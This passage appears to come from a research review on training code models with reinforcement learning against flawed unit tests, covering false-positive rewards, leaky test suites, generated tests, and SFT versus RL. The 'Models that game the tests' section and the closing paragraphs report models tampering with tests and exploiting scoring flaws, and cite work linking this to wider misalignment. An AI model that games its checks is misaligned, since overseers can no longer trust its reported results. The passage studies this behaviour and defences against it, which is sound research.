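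Other papers cite this work as evidence of a tolerance of about 15%, but Plesner and colleagues say that their results don't establish a general threshold. The test set had only 90 problems, and at 20% the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

They also compared different kinds of error, each at a rate of 10%, and two language models that predicted the test results instead of running the code. Most of the scores are the average fraction of tests passed. The model scored 0.487 before training.

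| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Real test results | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All results in a group reversed | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test reversed for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| All results for one program reversed | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Single results reversed | 0.854 | 0.852 |
| Predictions by a 30-billion-parameter model | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Predictions by a 4-billion-parameter model | 0.704 | 0.652 |

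Reversing the rewards of a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, they cancel the updates from another 20% on average, leaving the average update at 60% of its original size. Reward errors for individual programs also create false signals in groups that should have none. When eight programs all fail every test, a whole-group error leaves their rewards equal. If each program has a separate 10% chance of a reward error, at least one of the eight gets an undeserved reward 57% of the time.

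The smaller judge did far more damage than any of the random errors. The policy's score on the real tests peaked early and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising, which is consistent with the policy learning what the judge accepts. However, there was only one run per judge, and the test scores and judge rewards were measured on different problems.

### Errors that happen every time

A test suite has no randomness in most coding problems. If it accepts a wrong program once, it accepts that program every time.

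In the sorting example, the three tests accept every correct program and half of the wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.5. The correct program and the one that removes duplicates both always pass, so GRPO does not favor the correct one. If the errors were random, the program that removes duplicates would pass only half the time, and GRPO would favor the correct program. As the third program disappears, the false-positive rate among the remaining wrong programs rises to 100% and $J$ falls to zero. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several answers earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others, and here that would be the wrong program.

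Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show how much this can matter, although on arithmetic rather than code. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals and gave a perfect checker different flaws:

- With random errors at rates of 20% and 50%, the models learned more slowly but ended with similar scores.
- Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also caused only a delay, because the models learned to use another format.
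- When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, progress stopped early. By about step 50, almost every answer earned a reward.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi.
- When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

Although the last two flaws look almost identical, a model can put "Certainly" in front of a proper calculation, whereas "python" led the model to write code it couldn't run and make up the output. The initial error rate was a poor predictor of collapse, since training could collapse even when the checker made very few false-positive errors at the start.

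### Training on a leaky test suite

Egashira and colleagues built flaws into the checker, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the flaws that real tests already have. Zhang trained two copies of a model on the same 250 MBPP problems. One was rewarded for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per problem.

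The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang trained it for 400 steps of GRPO in each version, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and used the same five random seeds for both. The experiment was small enough to run on consumer graphics cards. Zhang then repeated it on a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Zhang *preregistered* the main questions, which means setting the measurements and the criteria for success before seeing the results. Zhang would consider the original tests acceptable if using them lowered the score on 292 new problems, as measured with the extra tests, by less than 1.5 points.

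Training with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than training with the original tests, with an upper limit of 0.75 points at 95% confidence. This difference was within the margin, as were the results for the other two models, even though the scoring method should favour the model trained on the extra tests, if it favours either.

However, RL raised the scores by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the benefit. The experiment rules out serious damage at this scale, but it could easily have missed a loss that was moderate relative to the gain.

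The second preregistered result is that false positives were far more common on problems where the untrained model had already produced them. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and checked which ones passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 training problems where this happened, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. The sampled error rate for each problem also closely predicted its share of false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

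A developer can therefore find most of the weak tests before starting RL. Repairing the tests for just 18 problems would have removed about half of the false positives, though some of the tests needing repair were the extra ones.

The extra tests also make mistakes. In an exploratory analysis outside the preregistered claims, Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded false positives for the Qwen model and confirmed that 47.6% were incorrect programs. The rest included correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected, as well as timeouts and unclear cases. The estimate fell from 68.8% as Zhang found more faults in the tests. The experiment therefore compares a suite that accepts incorrect code with one that sometimes rejects correct code, which could hide part of the benefit of stricter tests.

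The model didn't seem to learn to exploit the weak tests. About 15% of rewarded programs were false positives, both early in training and at the end. Among programs that the original tests accepted, the untrained models already made most of the common mistakes Zhang checked at least as often as the trained models did. A preregistered follow-up trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no increase in this share, although it could have missed a rise of about 4 percentage points in the Llama model.

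This is surprising because the tests did reward wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so only wrong code received positive advantages.

A likely explanation is that each weakness applied to a different problem. Writing "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic question, so every update reinforced the same habit. Forgetting about duplicates earns a reward only when the task involves duplicates and the tests don't, and the same carelessness fails on most other problems. If so, a larger model or one trained for longer could still learn a habit that earns rewards on many problems, and Zhang limits the conclusions to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems.

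Zhang also looked for damage on new problems that resembled the leaky training ones. On these, the Qwen model scored 1.6 points lower after training on the original tests than after training on the extra tests, but the DeepSeek model scored 1.4 points higher. The clearest problem was that the original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without any matching improvement on new problems, so the reward alone would have misled a developer.

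### Better tests for contest problems

Wrong programs, especially slow ones, have more ways to pass the tests on contest problems. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A simple program that walks each path is fast on random trees, which are shallow, but far too slow when the tree is one long chain, which random tests almost never include.

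Their software creates tests for problems that already have correct human solutions:

1. GPT-4o writes small test inputs, as well as programs that generate larger random ones.
2. GPT-4o also describes several flawed solutions and writes programs that generate inputs meant to break them.
3. Another program written by GPT-4o discards invalid inputs.
4. Human solutions supply the expected outputs. The software keeps them only if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

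HardTests, a set of 26,600 coding problems with tests, cost about $0.23 per problem to produce. The HardTests paper compared its tests with the existing ones in TACO, using programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of the programs that passed the TACO tests, 61% were correct, compared with 79% for HardTests. On the hardest problems, the figures were 18% for TACO and 56% for HardTests. HardTests also accepted 92% of the correct programs, compared with 79% for TACO.

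To see whether better tests produce a better coder, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with each set of tests. The table shows the results on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Tests used in training | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| TACO | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

The model trained with HardTests scored 2.5 points higher at pass@1 than the one trained with TACO's tests, and 7.6 points higher, or about eight problems, at pass@10. RL with HardTests improved on the starting model by only about one point at pass@1. With one run per set of tests and at most 100 training steps, the pass@1 differences could be due to chance. TACO's tests produce more false positives and more false negatives than HardTests, so the experiment also can't show which did more harm.

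Still, better tests seem to have mattered more here than in Zhang's experiment, plausibly because the error rates differed. About 15% of the rewarded programs in Zhang's runs were false positives. If Qwen3-4B's mistakes resembled those of the model used to measure the tests, most of the programs that TACO's tests accepted on the hardest problems were wrong.

### Training a test writer

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests. The model writes 16 of each for every problem, and software runs every program on every test. Programs earn rewards for passing the problem's existing tests. A new test earns a point for each wrong program it rejects, if it accepts all the correct ones. If it rejects any correct program, it loses a point for each wrong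 program it accepts.

In the sorting example, both correct programs pass the test `[2, 1, 2]` → `[1, 2, 2]` and all six wrong ones fail it, so the test scores 6. The correct programs fail the faulty test `[2, 1, 2]` → `[1, 2]`, while the three wrong programs that remove duplicates pass it, so it scores −3. All eight programs pass the test `[1, 2]` → `[1, 2]`, so it scores 0.

But those scores depend on knowing which programs are correct, and CURE determines this with the existing tests. If those are the three weak tests, the programs that remove duplicates count as correct, so the good test appears to reject correct programs and scores 0, while the ordinary test `[4, 2]` → `[2, 4]` scores 3. This method therefore can't be relied on to find the weaknesses in the tests it starts from, and may even train the model to avoid the tests that would expose them.

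Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, developed a similar method called CoVer. It rewards a test according to how much its result reveals about the fraction of existing tests that a program passes. It also removes tests that duplicate one another, keeping 16 of every 32. These are the average pass@1 scores on five coding benchmarks, starting from general Qwen2.5 models:

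| Model size | Before training | After CURE | After CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.2 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| 14 billion parameters | 35.8 | 42.1 | 42.9 |

CURE gained an average of 5.3 points across both model sizes. CoVer gained 5.8 points on the smaller model and 7.1 on the larger one. Its small lead over CURE is uncertain because the CURE scores come from the earlier paper, which used slightly different problem sets for two of the benchmarks.

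These gains also include the effect of ordinary RL. Both methods reward programs only for passing the existing tests, so the new tests don't make the coder's reward more accurate. They can help only because the same weights learn both tasks. Wang and colleagues report that CURE did better than training only the coder, but show the difference only in a chart, without numbers. Sharing weights between tasks can also do harm. When Batjargal and Tomuro trained a coder to compare and repair programs, its HumanEval score fell.

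CURE raised the accuracy of the tests themselves far more, by 37.8 points on average. The better tests helped when the model wrote 16 programs and used its own tests to choose one, raising accuracy by 9.0 points.

One experiment did use a trained test writer to supply the reward. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B for 150 steps with tests written by their 4-billion-parameter model, and it improved about as much as it did with the existing tests. This would be valuable for problems that have no tests. But the test writer was trained on problems that had tests, and 150 steps may be too few for the policy to start writing incorrect code that passes the generated tests.

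### Models that game the tests

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like real attempts to solve the task. Models can also learn to pass the tests without trying to solve the task, especially when they can change the software that scores their code.

Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of this:

- In one study, two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests during RL, and their real performance then stopped improving.
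- In another, a small model called Phi-4-mini ended up gaming the tests in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.
- On tasks that involve using software tools, 13 leading models exploited flaws in the scoring at rates between 0% and 22.3%.

Incorrect code can also pass the tests for real software projects. For 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated search found a wrong patch that passed the tests. This doesn't show that models trained on such tasks learn to submit these patches, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on that question.

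MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, cited by Zhang, reported in 2025 that a model that learns to game its tests can also become misaligned in ways that go beyond coding. Ordinary false positives may not have this effect, because they don't resemble cheating.

Tightening the scoring software for tool-use tasks cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. An automated repair process fixed 9 of 11 vulnerable coding tasks for $3.60. For Phi-4-mini, reducing the advantage of rollouts whose internal activity resembled gaming lowered the rate of gaming from 99.9% to 24.9%. The share of problems the model solved rose tenfold, but only to 12.0%.

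Using a perfect checker only occasionally has limited effect. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using one every tenth step was enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model kept using the trigger word.

Language models used to detect test gaming also miss much of it, particularly when the code looks reasonable. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during RL, each on one task or a few models.

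### The same weak tests in SFT

RFT uses the same tests to choose its examples, so it accepts the same wrong programs. In the sorting example, it would keep five programs, three of them wrong. A model that fitted these examples perfectly would remove duplicates 60% of the time, and more passes through the same data wouldn't change that. GRPO would keep drawing new programs and reinforcing whichever kind is more common, right or wrong, so the share of wrong programs could rise well above 60%. It could also find a way to pass the tests that isn't in the RFT examples. SFT on human solutions doesn't depend on the tests unless someone used them to filter the solutions.

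The evidence for this difference is incomplete because none of these experiments trained one model with both RFT and RL on the same weak tests and counted the wrong programs each method produced. Zhang tested only RL and found none of the growth in false positives expected from the argument.

He et al. did use SFT to train Qwen3-4B on its own programs, but they varied which programs to keep and used HardTests throughout. The model scored 36.0 at pass@1 after training on programs that passed and 34.0 after training on ones that failed. It scored 32.8 after training on a random mixture, lower than with the failed programs alone, so differences of this size are probably not reliable. All three scores were below the starting model's 38.5.

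A study of test tampering in Gupta and Joshi's survey provides the best evidence that RL amplifies behavior that SFT only introduces. Six models first went through SFT on a stronger model's answers, only 1.2% of which involved tampering. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to tamper within 100 steps of RL. Tampering peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts, and the two models' real performance collapsed. The other four tampered rarely or never, so RL doesn't always amplify a bad example. Using an accurate check to filter out SFT answers that didn't solve the task removed the inherited tampering.
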